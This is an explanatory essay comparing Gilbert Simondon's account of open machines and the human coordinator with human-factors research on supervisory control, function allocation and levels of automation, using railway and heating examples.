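# Simondon's human coordinator and human-factors research on automation and oversight

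## What problem do Simondon and human-factors research share?

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) was a French philosopher best known for *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* (*On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*), a 1958 book about machines. In it he argued that the most advanced machines stay open to information from outside, and that a group of such machines needs a person to coordinate it. Human-factors research, also known as ergonomics, is the study of how people work with technical systems. It examines, for example, whether a pilot can read the altimeter, how long a plant operator can watch a steady dial before her attention lapses, and what a driver does when an automated car returns control. The field took shape in military laboratories during the Second World War and later moved into airliners and control rooms.

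Simondon and human-factors researchers both ask what remains for a person to do once a machine can run by itself. In most workplaces, somebody still chooses what the machine should make, notices when it jams, and gets it to work with the machine next to it. Simondon and the researchers agree that this work matters, but they disagree about what kind of work it is.

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do, including the small decisions inside the task. In a house with central heating, a thermostat controls when the boiler fires, whereas someone shovelling coal used to do this. The operator is the person who works the system, in this case the resident. She sets the dial to twenty degrees, notices if the radiators are cold in January, and switches the boiler off if it starts to bang. Engineers use the term supervisory control for a larger-scale version of this arrangement,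 in which a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and intervenes, while the computer runs the process.

Human oversight is a duty. Suppose the same boiler heats a care home, and the law requires the home to have someone who understands the heating system, watches it and can correct it. The law demands human oversight even if no one in the building can do it well. An AI agent, finally, is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. An agent told to cut the winter's heating bill might read the weather forecast, reprogram the thermostat, compare tariffs and sign a contract with a new supplier. The person who set the task still has a role, but it is harder to define because she cannot know in advance which decisions there will be to check.

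### Simondon and the argument over automation

Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023) outline Simondon's life in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*, a collection of texts for teachers. From 1948 to 1955 he taught philosophy at a lycée in Tours, along with Greek, Latin, literature and physics. He took a degree in psychology in 1950. In 1958 he defended two theses. Jean Hyppolite supervised the main one, on individuation, the process by which something becomes an individual. Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher and historian of the life sciences, supervised the complementary thesis, on technical objects, which Aubier published the same year.

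His posts after that were largely in psychology. At Poitiers he founded a laboratory of experimental psychology, so unfamiliarity with laboratories doesn't explain what separated him from the people who ran experiments on operators. In 1962 he organized a colloquium on the concept of information at Royaumont, where he introduced one of the speakers, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1965 he became professor of psychology at the Sorbonne.

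In *Gilbert Simondon und die Existenzweise technischer Objekte*, the historian of technology Martina Heßler (2016) places Simondon's book on technical objects in the public debate that broke out in the 1950s as factories began to automate. She deliberately simplifies the debate into two camps. One feared that machines would enslave people, make them superfluous, or turn them into attendants who clean and grease the equipment and carry off its waste. The other celebrated the person as a sovereign who commands the automatic plant by pushing buttons.

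Simondon opposed both the fear of machines and the dream of mastery. He attributed the fear to ignorance and compared it to hatred of foreigners, since people reject the machine as a stranger because they do not see the human thought in it. He treated the dream of mastery as a lust for power that reduces the machine to a means. He also did not want to go back to the workshop and the hand tool, as critics of industry usually did. Heßler finds his position unusually independent for its time. The contrast she draws with the two camps supports this, because both assume that the issue between person and machine is which one rules the other, and Simondon drops that assumption.

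Simondon focused instead on knowledge. In a passage that Heßler quotes at length, he describes a worker who knows what goes into the machine and what comes out of it, but not what happens in between. He adds that this is true even of the worker who controls the machine, if controlling it means only triggering a sequence that its builders set. He calls the resulting estrangement alienation, but he uses the term differently from Marx, who attributed alienation to who owned the machine. According to Bardin and Menegalle's *Introduction to Simondon* (2015), he saw Soviet collectivism, American capitalism and the planned economies of Western Europe as part of one age, in which culture had fallen out of step with its own technology.

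Simondon did not use "automation" as engineers now do. His word automatism means a machine running through a predetermined course, closed to outside information. A timer that fires the boiler at six every morning, whatever the weather, comes close to this, but a thermostat does not, because it responds to the room's temperature. In the French text that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, he ranks automatism as a rather low degree of technical perfection. He also says that automation, by which he means the use of automatism to organize industry, has more economic or social significance than technical. Saying that "Simondon opposed automation" is therefore likely to mislead, because much of what engineers call automation today responds to information, which he would have counted in its favour.

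### From knobs and dials to supervisors

Human-factors research began with a practical embarrassment. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history into three phases of fifteen years, and warns that any such scheme reflects the experience of the person who draws it up. (The text appeared in a journal issue of 2020, but the story stops in 1985, and Sheridan writes of the years just before as recent.)

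The first phase runs from 1940 to 1955. The war put large numbers of people in charge of new machines in situations where a mistake could kill them. Many of these machines had displays that people could not read, cockpits too tight for large men, or controls that small men could not reach. Governments set psychologists, physiologists and physicians to work on the problem, and their field was nicknamed "knobs and dials engineering". Many of the laboratories stayed open after the war, and researchers founded professional societies and compiled handbooks of "human engineering data". Commercial aviation was the first industry to take the results seriously. Car makers followed with less conviction, and Sheridan remarks that they sometimes put chrome trim ahead of safety.

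In the second phase, from 1955 to 1970, researchers modelled the person at the controls using control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep a machine on course by feeding its errors back into it. Arnold Tustin had already done this in Britain during the war. For one narrow class of tasks, such as steering and tracking, the models came to predict a person's response with 95 per cent accuracy. Sheridan singles out a 1965 finding by McRuer and his colleagues that operators adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave in roughly the same way even when the machine changes. For example, a pilot responds more briskly when the aircraft is sluggish. Researchers therefore needed to model the person and machine together, rather than the person alone. Simondon's book falls in the early years of this phase, and the finding would have suited him, though he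 came to his own interest in the relation between person and machine without any equations.

Computers dominated the third phase, from 1970 to 1985. Equations for steering were of little help with medical diagnosis or spreadsheets, so researchers began to model thinking, which respectable psychologists had until recently refused to treat as a scientific topic. The older work on displays and controls continued. Sheridan notes that the nuclear industry "discovered" human factors only after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

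Supervisory control came out of this third phase. Sheridan describes its development in six steps. In the first, the operator handles the task directly. In the second, displays and controls come between the operator and the task. In the third, a computer improves the displays and can carry out short sequences without checking the result. In the fourth, the computer answers the operator's questions and, for short periods, runs the process through its own sensors and motors. In the fifth, one computer near the operator helps with planning and diagnosis, while another does the work at a distance, such as on the sea floor or in orbit. In the sixth, one person supervises several such processes at once.

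### Two answers and two methods

At the end of this sequence, Sheridan asks nearly the same question as Simondon. He writes that the human supervisor is left with planning, setting goals and teaching the machine, and that artificial intelligence researchers were already trying to automate the planning. He suggests that the last human role might be to decide what is good and what is not, and he knew of nobody who claimed a computer could do that.

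The two answers give the person different positions. Sheridan calls the remote-controlled robot a versatile "slave" to the individual who supervises it. Simondon rejects the same image. In the passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, he writes that the human being is far from being the overseer of a gang of slaves and resembles the conductor of an orchestra. Engineers have long used "slave" as a technical term for a device that follows another, so the metaphor shouldn't be given too much weight, but it does match a real difference between the two jobs. Sheridan's supervisor stands above the process and steps in when it goes wrong, whereas Simondon's coordinator works among the machines and makes them compatible with one another, which takes plenty of work even when nothing goes wrong.

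Their methods differ more sharply than their answers. Simondon studies what machines are, how they work and how they develop, and from this he concludes what kind of person they require. No experiment supports this conclusion, and it is not obvious what experiment could. Heßler, reading him as a historian, asks whether his "open machine" describes twentieth-century technology or remains a demand that hardly anyone has met. She observes that the way people actually dealt with technology in that century too often looks nothing like the informed use he had in mind. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the coordinator, because Simondon can say what the role should be without showing that anyone could fill it.

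Human-factors researchers put people in front of displays and count their errors, or reconstruct an accident minute by minute to find out what the operator knew. They can show that a role is too hard for the people who hold it, as the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge did in 1983 when she described how automating a process can enlarge its operator's problems. But the method has to take something as fixed. Sheridan concedes that analysts were long happy to accept a system's goals as given and measure performance against them, and anyone who does this will tend to see departures from those goals as faults. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes this complaint about the field as a whole, arguing that it usually treats variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, although its own remedies of training, procedures, design and automation would not work without people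 who adapt. It argues for valuing looseness in people, much as Simondon valued a certain looseness in machines.

### Did either side read the other?

The one direct trace of contact is a remark Simondon makes late in his 1958 book about "human engineering", an English phrase that American researchers used for their own work. Bardin and Carrozzini's *Organising invention through technical mentality* quotes it. Simondon holds that human engineering does not go very far if it stops at organizing the organs of command and control. It has to reach the basis of communication between human and machine. For that, the person needs a technical culture, a stock of forms in the mind that can meet the forms built into the machine, because without it the signal means nothing to them.

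On a narrow reading, Simondon's remark is about the design of controls and displays, and means that a well-placed gauge is no use to someone who does not understand what it measures. The mention of command and control favours that reading. Bardin and Carrozzini take "human engineering" more broadly, as a name for Simondon's own project of bringing technical progress into a society's culture. They also connect it with "human manipulation", an expression he uses in his essay *Culture and technics* (1965) for the upbringing of children and the imposition of one group's culture on another. The remark shows that Simondon knew the phrase "human engineering" and thought little of a human engineering confined to controls, but it does not show which studies he had read, if any.

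No citation of Simondon in human-factors research has been found so far, though a thorough search of the field's journals might still find one. Language partly explains this. *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, an article in the philosophy of technology, attributes the obscurity of Simondon's book to the lack of an English translation. A partial translation did exist, and the book had an early Canadian reader, John Hart, who wrote a preface for it, according to the editorial introduction to Simondon and Le Moyne (2009), *Entretien sur la mécanologie*, an interview on the science of machines. The English version by Malaspina and Rogove, which most anglophone readers of Simondon now use, dates from 2017, when human-factors research was already more than seventy years old.

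Two indirect links are better documented. One is Georges Friedmann, a French sociologist of work. Heßler notes that Simondon's bibliography, only three pages long, includes Friedmann's *Le travail en miettes* (1956), a study of how industry had broken labour into fragments. Friedmann also knew the applied psychologists. *L'alliance Théorie/Pratique chez le sociologue du travail* (2017) reprints his response to the opening session of a 1953 international congress of applied psychology in Paris, held just as ergonomics was emerging as a discipline. He could have carried ideas between these psychologists and Simondon, but there is no evidence yet that he did.

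The other link is cybernetics. In *Technical Mentality*, a posthumous essay, Simondon (2009) traces cybernetics to the mathematics of automatic regulators, especially those that fly aircraft. Sheridan names Wiener's *Cybernetics* among the works behind the second phase of his own field. Both sides inherited the theory of feedback. The engineers used it to write the same kind of equations for the pilot as for the plane. Simondon admired the theory but refused to take that step. As Heßler explains, his main objection to cybernetics was that it treated living beings and machines as the same kind of thing.

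## Why did Simondon say that advanced machines need a human coordinator?

Engineers who wrote the same kind of equations for the pilot as for the plane could treat the pilot as one more component. Having refused that step, Simondon (1958), in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, had to say what a person contributes that a machine cannot. The core of his answer fills two pages of the introduction, pages 11 and 12 of the 2012 French edition. He wrote them against people he called idolaters of the machine, who hold that a machine improves as it becomes more automatic, and that enough automatism would eventually join all machines into a single one. His reply has five steps:

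1. To make a machine fully automatic, its builders have to give up many of the things it could have done.
2. A machine's technical level therefore depends on something other than automatism, namely a margin of indeterminacy, the part of its functioning that its builders left open.
3. The margin lets information from outside change what the machine does.
4. Machines that respond to information can form a technical ensemble, that is, several machines working together as they do in a workshop or a rail network.
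5. An ensemble of open machines needs a person who interprets the machines to one another and coordinates them.

Simondon gives reasons, or at least examples, for the first four steps, but he only asserts the need for a person. He writes that open machines taken together assume "man as permanent organizer", and immediately compares this person to the conductor of an orchestra.

### What makes a machine open

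Simondon's main example of a margin of indeterminacy is the calculating machines of the 1950s. Such a machine has a very large range of possible circuit connections, and a program works by ruling most of them out. Because the range is wide, the same machine can extract a cube root or translate a simple text with a small vocabulary. A machine wired only for cube roots would be more automatic but could do less. The margin is therefore a set of possible courses that a program or a signal narrows to one, rather than slack or imprecision.

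Simondon's example of automatism sold as progress comes from the car industry. In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, the first chapter of the same book, he describes manufacturers who dropped the starting crank, which let a driver turn the engine over by hand if the electric starter failed. They advertised its absence as modern, and cars that still had one began to look slightly ridiculous. He says the change was technically a complication, because starting the car now depended entirely on the charge in its batteries. The change did remove a possibility, but drivers too weak to turn a crank lost nothing they could use, which shows how much his ranking leaves out.

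A margin can be too wide as well as too narrow. *The Secret Life of Machines* (2023), a blogger's commentary on the book, reproduces a passage from Part Two in which Simondon places information halfway between pure chance and absolute regularity. A clock that nothing can disturb receives no information, and neither does a loose contact that jumps at every vibration. Somebody has to set the margin between these extremes. This explains why Simondon says in the introduction that a person intervenes even when one oscillator, a circuit that beats at a regular rate, sends pulses that keep another in step with no person between them. The person regulates the margin so that the two can exchange as much information as possible. The pulses would not shift the second circuit if it held its own rhythm too stiffly, and any stray noise would shift it if it held that rhythm too loosely.

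Simondon calls advanced machines "open", but he also describes technical progress as a kind of closing. He calls an early petrol engine abstract because each part does its one job in turn and interacts as little as possible with the others. In a later engine the parts depend on one another. The cooling fins on the cylinder head, originally added to carry off heat, also act as ribs that stop the head from deforming, so the metal can be thinner, and thinner metal cools faster. He calls this change concretization. In a fully concrete engine, each important part is so tied to the rest that it "cannot be anything other than what it is". The two ideas are compatible if the closing concerns the parts inside a machine and the opening concerns the machine's relations with whatever is outside it. In an extract in Crevoisier and Widmaier that supports this reading, Simondon says that as an object gains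 internal coherence, it can leave the laboratory or workshop that once protected it, and its relations with other objects regulate it instead.

In a later text on the psychology and sociology of technology, which they also reprint, he gives "open" another sense. A closed object is complete when it goes on sale and can then only wear out, while an open one remains to some extent under construction. He says a locomotive outlasts a car because its makers design it for periodic overhaul, and fitters can take it apart and repair it piece by piece. A machine can be open to information without being open to repair. A sealed mobile phone responds to more signals than any locomotive of his day, but its owner may be unable to change the battery. Both kinds of openness matter to a coordinator, who can adjust a machine that responds to information but can rebuild it only if it comes apart.

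The claim that closed machines cannot form an ensemble is too strong. If one timer fires a boiler at six in the morning and another opens the heating valve at ten past, they work together without exchanging anything, because somebody matched their settings beforehand. But if the boiler lights late, the valve opens on cold water. Simondon can fairly claim that machines need openness to keep working together when circumstances change, as they constantly do in a rail network or a factory.

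### A conductor, and why not an overseer

Simondon compares the coordinator to a conductor, who can direct the players only because he can interpret the piece as they do, and with similar intensity. The conductor sets the tempo, but the players' performance changes his decisions as he makes them, and through him each player affects how the others play. The comparison places the coordinator inside the group he directs, where he is also influenced by it. A rail controller who sent out trains by the timetable without noticing how they were running would not be a coordinator in this sense.

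Simondon rejects the image of the overseer of a gang of slaves, which he traces to a contradiction in the culture around him. People treat machines as merely useful matter but also fear them as hostile robots, so they speak of machines in the service of man, hoping that slavery will prevent rebellion. Simondon says that the robot in this sense does not exist, because it is imaginary and has no more inner life than a statue.

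Simondon argues that machines cannot rebel in a note accompanying his work on individuation. *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024) includes the note in a set of extracts for students. He writes that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. A machine can go wrong, and may then behave much as a mad animal does, but to revolt it would have to change the ends it pursues. If he is right, an overseer has no need to guard against insubordination, though she may still have to watch for faults, as a mechanic would.

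Simondon argues that the craftsman in the workshop carried the tools and supplied the movement, a job that a machine would later do. He thinks the craftsman had been standing in for machines that did not yet exist, although their arrival seemed to push him out of a place that was naturally his. Near the end of the book, on pages that Crevoisier and Widmaier place first in their selection, Simondon concludes that human beings are by nature inventors, and living beings able to solve problems of compatibility between machines. A person works among the machines, at their level, and "more than he governs them, he makes them compatible". On this view, technical life consists less in overseeing machines than in taking charge of how they relate.

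Simondon uses "coordinator" for several jobs that he does not clearly separate. His examples of large technical ensembles help distinguish them. In a passage about the respect such ensembles command, he lists a main road out of a big city, a port, a centre that regulates rail traffic and the control tower of an airfield. He says that these are key points of a network, and that they impress people who understand them because of their position in it, regardless of the equipment they contain. He does not describe the staff, but their work is easy to infer.

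The controller in the rail centre is coordinating when she holds a freight train on a side track so that a late express can pass. She is interpreting when her panel shows a train on a stretch of line where no train should be, and she has to work out whether a wagon has come loose, a rail has broken or a sensor has failed, and what the signals further up the line should do in each case. If the railway then connects to a neighbouring one whose trains use different signalling equipment, somebody has to devise a way for the two systems to work together, which Simondon would call inventing. The three skills overlap, but a timetable program can take over much of the coordinating and almost none of the interpreting or inventing.

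Simondon writes most about inventing. In another extract in the same collection, he compares a new technical object to an arch, which is stable only once it is complete. The inventor therefore has to work from a whole that does not exist yet, and Simondon holds that this ability to anticipate is found neither in nature nor in existing machines.

Simondon's control tower example also involves several institutions, which are harder to see in his orchestra example. A controller rarely deals with aircraft directly. She talks to pilots, who do their own interpreting, and both follow rules that others wrote. Yet Simondon speaks of "man" among "machines", as if one person faced a group of devices, and critics have faulted him for neglecting institutions.

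### Must the interpreter be human?

Simondon's argument against a single machine made of all machines applies to a closed automaton, which could not take in what the others were doing. It does not rule out an open machine that interprets and coordinates other open machines, and software agents now coordinate other software agents. His orchestra analogy does not establish the need for a coordinator either, because the members of a string quartet play without a conductor by listening to one another. As machines get better at responding to outside information, they become more like the quartet, so the responsiveness that makes an ensemble possible could also make its coordinator unnecessary.

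Simondon's earlier essay on cybernetics, written in 1953 and excerpted by Alombert, makes the difficulty worse. In it he says that a calculating machine replaces a person in a particular function rather than imitating the person. It reaches the same result through different operations, for instance by using binary arithmetic where a person would use decimal. If machines can take over arithmetic by their own method, he needs a reason why they could not take over coordination in the same way.

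Simondon's reason rests partly on a contrast between machine and human memory, which he develops in Part Two of the book. A machine can store an enormous number of contents without selecting among them, and it keeps them separate from the scheme used to file them, much as a computer keeps a document separate from its name. Human memory is selective and recovers form more than detail. *The Secret Life of Machines* quotes Simondon as saying that new content takes form on the content already there, so that "the living is that in which the a posteriori becomes a priori". What someone has learned from experience becomes the means by which she takes in the next experience. A mechanic who has once heard a bearing fail hears every later engine differently, whereas adding a tape of that noise to a shelf of tapes leaves the others unchanged. The mechanic has acquired a new code. Simondon thinks an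 interpreter needs this ability because two machines built separately will not share a code until somebody finds one.

Simondon's other reason is that a machine cannot question its own goals. In the note on individuation, he grants that a machine can correct itself by measuring the gap between its target and its result and using that measurement to reduce the gap. He even considers a machine that adjusts its own goal-seeking mechanisms as it runs. He says this is still training, which fits a machine ever more tightly to one environment, whereas learning, in his sense, makes a living being more available to different environments. A person can also undergo what he calls a conversion, in which information that does not fit her existing structure accumulates and she changes that structure, including her goals. A machine's axioms stay fixed throughout an operation, and its structure determines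 in advance what kind of information it can take in, so nothing it receives can put that structure in question. Simondon therefore says that a machine has "questions" to solve, while a person has "problems", because she may herself be part of the difficulty.

The argument about ends suits Simondon's purpose better than the other argument, because it explains what even a very capable coordinating machine would lack. A program that balances traffic across a rail network to minimize total delay may do so better than any human controller. But if a flood cuts off a town, somebody has to decide that supplying the town now matters more than punctuality, and on Simondon's account the program cannot reach that decision by minimizing delay.

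If no machine can change its own ends or devise its own codes, a person must do so whenever they need changing. In the introduction, Simondon goes further than this premise supports and makes the person a "permanent" presence. A designer can build expectations into a machine and then leave. Once she has given a thermostat its set temperature, for example, nobody has to interpret anything until someone wants a different one.

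The French word *l'homme* can mean a man or mankind, so Simondon's claim can be read in two ways. *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* puts the idea in the plural, with humans as conductors of a "world-orchestra" of artifacts. Read that way, the claim is almost certainly true, but it requires only that people decide, somewhere and at some time, what machines are for. It is a claim about work only if it means that a particular person has to be on duty while the machines run, and the arguments about memory and ends do not establish this.

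Simondon's note on individuation contains material for a stronger case. He says that as a self-adjusting machine adapts to its surroundings, it steadily reduces its own margin of indeterminacy. If so, an open machine left to itself will tend to close, and someone has to keep reopening it. That would be a reason for a lasting human presence, but he gives no examples to support his generalization about adaptive machines. In the same note, he says that a machine is more perfect the more its automatism lets it regulate itself towards a predetermined end. This is hard to reconcile with the introduction, where he treats automatism as a low degree of perfection. He seems to use the word more broadly in the note, to include self-regulation.

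The argument so far depends on Simondon's claims about what machines cannot do, and some of those claims have aged better than others. Reigeluth (2017), in *Aliénation, travail et culture technique chez Simondon*, points out that people value a learning algorithm partly for results that nobody expected. He asks how to conceive of a technical object whose purpose depends partly on its own activity and no longer only on norms that someone wrote into it. Learning algorithms most weaken Simondon's contrast between human and machine memory. In a neural network, the training examples shape how the network encodes the next input, which comes close to what Simondon reserved for living things. His argument about ends holds up better, because a network that adjusts itself to reduce an error its engineers defined is still being trained in Simondon's sense, however surprising its output.

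The blog *The Secret Life of Machines* calls Simondon's contrast between the living and the machine a definition more than an observation. That seems right, because he did not treat it as something to find out by examining machines. The blogger reads "life" in Simondon as a way of interacting with one's surroundings, which need not be limited to biological organisms. On that reading, a sufficiently inventive machine could in principle be the coordinator. Simondon rules this out in Part Two, where he writes that the integrating function of life in a technical ensemble "can be ensured only by human beings". His argument offers little to persuade a reader who doubts the definition.

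### Ignorance of machines, and the schooling against it

Simondon thought the coordinator had to be human, but that most people could not do the job. A worker who spends every day at the same machine loses sight of how it functions, because repetition blurs her awareness of it. Owners and managers see its costs and output. Scientists see a theoretical law put to practical use rather than how the device works. His best candidate is an "organization engineer", something like a sociologist or psychologist of machines, who would live among them as their responsible and inventive conscience. He also calls for a mechanologist, a specialist who would study machines as a psychologist studies minds.

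He calls this ignorance of machines the most powerful cause of alienation in the modern world, and says that machines themselves do not cause the alienation. People are estranged from machines because their culture finds meaning and value in paintings and poems but treats machines as merely useful. In a passage from the book's conclusion that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, he says that a person who merely uses a technical object learns as much from it as from a book propping up a table leg. The objects that alienate most, he adds, are those that manufacturers design for ignorant users. He would prefer an economy in which the user of a machine owned it, chose it and maintained it herself.

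Barthelemy (2012), in *Glossary Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, connects this to Simondon's criticism of the habit of treating technology as a set of means for human work. This habit makes people judge a machine by its use and forget how it works. It also misdirects their complaints, since in Simondon's view one can condemn what people do with a technology but not the technology itself.

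The owner, then, is as estranged from the machine as the worker. Reigeluth finds this the most useful part of the theory, and explains it as a division of knowledge. Owners understand technical ensembles and workers understand the elements, the tools and parts, but neither group understands the machine, which lies between the two. If the workers took over the factory, they would own machines that they still did not understand. Reigeluth also thinks that Simondon was unfair to Marx and to the workers who smashed looms. Marx's theory of alienation concerns more than ownership, and the workers may not have feared or despised machinery, since breaking it was perhaps their only way to strike at owners who held all the power. Owners can also live comfortably with their ignorance because law and capital protect them from its effects, which workers feel every day.

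The objection shows that understanding machines has limits as a cure for alienation. A weaver who understood the power loom perfectly would still have had her wages cut. Simondon does not deny that economic alienation exists, but he thinks it may be one form of a deeper estrangement that lies in work itself. He offers little to someone whose trouble is mainly economic.

Simondon's remedy is for schools to teach the basic patterns of causality and regulation as universally as they teach the foundations of literature. A child should know what self-regulation is, or positive reaction (now usually called positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause), just as she knows mathematical theorems. In *Simondon's Technical Culture and a Politics of Problems*, Daechsel compares the place Simondon gives this schooling with that of literacy, as a condition of taking a meaningful part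 in society. *Introduction to Simondon* describes his 1965 essay "Culture and Technics" as a restatement of the political purpose behind his earlier work, a social pedagogy of technology.

Simondon's political purpose is already clear in 1958. He argues that people in authority still govern by ideas that come from farming and the crafts, although they now govern people and machines together. Even their ideas of farming are second-hand, because they have never ploughed a field themselves, unlike Cincinnatus, the Roman who left his plough to take command. They receive information about how things are going in a form they cannot read. This is the coordinator's problem on the scale of a country, which is why a single well-trained engineer in the control room would not have satisfied Simondon.

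Such schooling would only partly prepare someone for the control room. A controller who learned about feedback at school will understand why one late train delays six others, but she won't know from this that the sensor outside a particular tunnel gives false readings in wet weather. Simondon distinguishes isolated facts about how devices work from a "culture of technics", which includes how a type of machine developed and where it is going. That culture would help her with the next generation of sensors, but she needs time on the job, and work that lets her keep learning, to understand the one outside the tunnel.

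## How do levels of automation divide work between people and computers?

Seven years before Simondon's book appeared, ten American psychologists tried to decide which parts of an air traffic controller's job a machine could take over. The US Air Navigation Development Board paid for the study because it wanted a long-range research plan. The comparison of people and machines that Fitts published in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) became the usual starting point for function allocation, the engineers' term for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines.

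Fitts and his colleagues listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, recognizing patterns in what they saw and heard, improvising, recalling a relevant fact long after learning it, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at five others: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work reliably, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and computation, and doing several things at once. By the group's figures, a person can see a match flare fifteen miles away on a dark night, but a disoriented pilot reading instruments needs about a second and a half to start levelling the aircraft.

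Fitts warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan considers Fitts's list out of date because sensors and computers now beat people in several of its categories.

Fitts and Simondon had similar ideas about two of the human advantages, judgment and flexibility. Fitts explained judgment by the way people fit new memories into what they already know. An experienced controller who meets a new kind of emergency can therefore draw on her memories of similar ones. Simondon later described human memory in much the same way. Fitts also held that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designer built in, so a system that needs flexibility should keep people in important roles. Simondon agreed that designers set a machine's margin of indeterminacy, but he wanted them to leave a wider one.

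The group had strong doubts about asking people to watch automatic equipment, since people who sit inactive for long periods grow bored and sometimes fall asleep. They proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that railways had long divided the work this way, with people keeping the traffic moving while automatic machinery did most of the guarding against collisions.

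### Ten levels for one decision

Fitts's list encourages a designer to give each task either to a person or to a machine. By the 1970s computers could do part of a task, and engineers needed a way to describe the arrangements in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were nearing the limits of safe depth, and many jobs on the sea bed varied too much for a machine with one fixed routine. Nobody could yet build a robot to do these jobs unaided, so the practical course was to give the computer some of the work and keep a person at the surface in charge.

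Their scale sets out ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the original table filled three pages. Later writers usually reproduce a shorter version, which the table here paraphrases. Its right-hand column shows what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
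|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Make every decision and carry it out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose among them and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among the few and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stop the action in time |
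| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Respond afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks | Ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Respond if the computer informs her |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At levels 1 to 4, the person carries out the action. At level 5 the computer acts only if she approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what it tells her afterwards.

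The number ten has no special significance. Sheridan later used a six-step version that merges several of the levels. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), adds a level 6.5 because he and his colleagues found that the scale lacked an important step between 6 and 7. A computer that announced its next action but allowed no veto would fit there.

### What the supervisor does

The scale covers only how much a person decides, so Sheridan separately describes what the supervisor does. She plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the computer as it carries the plan out, intervenes when something fails, and learns from experience. An example of a system that involves these functions is SUPERMAN, which T. L. Brooks developed experimentally as a thesis project at Sheridan's MIT laboratory in the late 1970s.

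Suppose the operator wants a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. She plans the job as a half-turn followed by a pull, repeated until the nut comes off. To teach the arm, she moves it to the nut and presses a button to record the position. She then sets the grip, records the half-turn and sets a limit on the resistance to the pull. If the resistance exceeds the limit, the nut is still on the thread, and the program repeats the half-turn and pull. Otherwise the program ends. She can save the program and join it to another that drops the nut into a box, then run both with one button.

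She monitors the remote arm while it works. She can intervene by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. By then the stick and the arm may be in different positions, so the system has to resolve the mismatch before she can steer. If the arm keeps dropping nuts, she learns from this and edits the program.

Learning also depends on how much freedom the organization allows. Sheridan notes that many analysts of industrial accidents thought the operators would have found the fault themselves if their training, procedures and equipment had tolerated small errors. Supervisors have little chance to discover how the system behaves if the organization treats every departure from procedure as an error.

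In a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, Sheridan and Verplank predicted that better computers would replace some human functions but place greater demands on others. They did not expect the demands on the supervisor to fall overall.

### One scale, four kinds of work

The 1978 scale covers choosing an action and carrying it out, but not the earlier work of finding out what is going on. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes that work by dividing automation into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each class ranges from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level in each. An airliner's ground proximity warning system, for example, collects and analyses information itself but only recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore.

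Consider software that resolves conflicts between trains. A slow freight train and a late express are both heading for a stretch of single track, and a controller has to decide which goes first. A designer might divide the work as follows:

- **Acquiring information (level 8).** The software reads the position and speed of every train on the network. It shows the controller only those that are more than two minutes late, although she can ask to see the others.
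- **Analysing it (level 7).** It projects the trains' movements half an hour ahead, finds that both will reach the single track at ten past two, and always displays the conflict.
- **Deciding (level 3).** It offers three plans. She can hold the freight train for six minutes, hold the express for four, or send the freight train by another route.
- **Acting (level 6).** Once she has chosen, it sets the points and signals after fifteen seconds unless she cancels.

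The average of these four levels is six, but that figure doesn't help the controller understand her job. The separate levels at least show where she has the most say. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for decisions, so they don't fit other kinds of work as neatly. A "veto", for example, has no obvious meaning when a sensor is reading a train's speed. For acquiring and analysing information, it is often clearer just to say that there is more or less automation.

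Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation mainly by how it affects the person who works with it, including her workload, her awareness of the situation and her skills. They do not recommend the highest level the technology allows. A designer would also consider how reliable the software is and how much harm a mistake would do. Holding the wrong train for four minutes does little harm, so a railway might let the software decide which trains to hold, but it might still want a controller to approve sending a heavy train over a weak bridge. The levels can also change during operation, for instance if the software takes on more decisions when thirty trains are late at once.

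### Is the work really divisible?

The controller in the train example has less power than she appears to have. At level 3 she makes the decision, but only from plans that the software worked out. If a faulty sensor reports a stopped train as punctual, the software leaves it off her screen and none of the three plans allows for it. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem with the original scale. They suggest that whoever filters the options may have more power than whoever picks one, if the person picking has no other way to learn what was possible. They therefore doubt that a higher level always means more autonomy for the machine.

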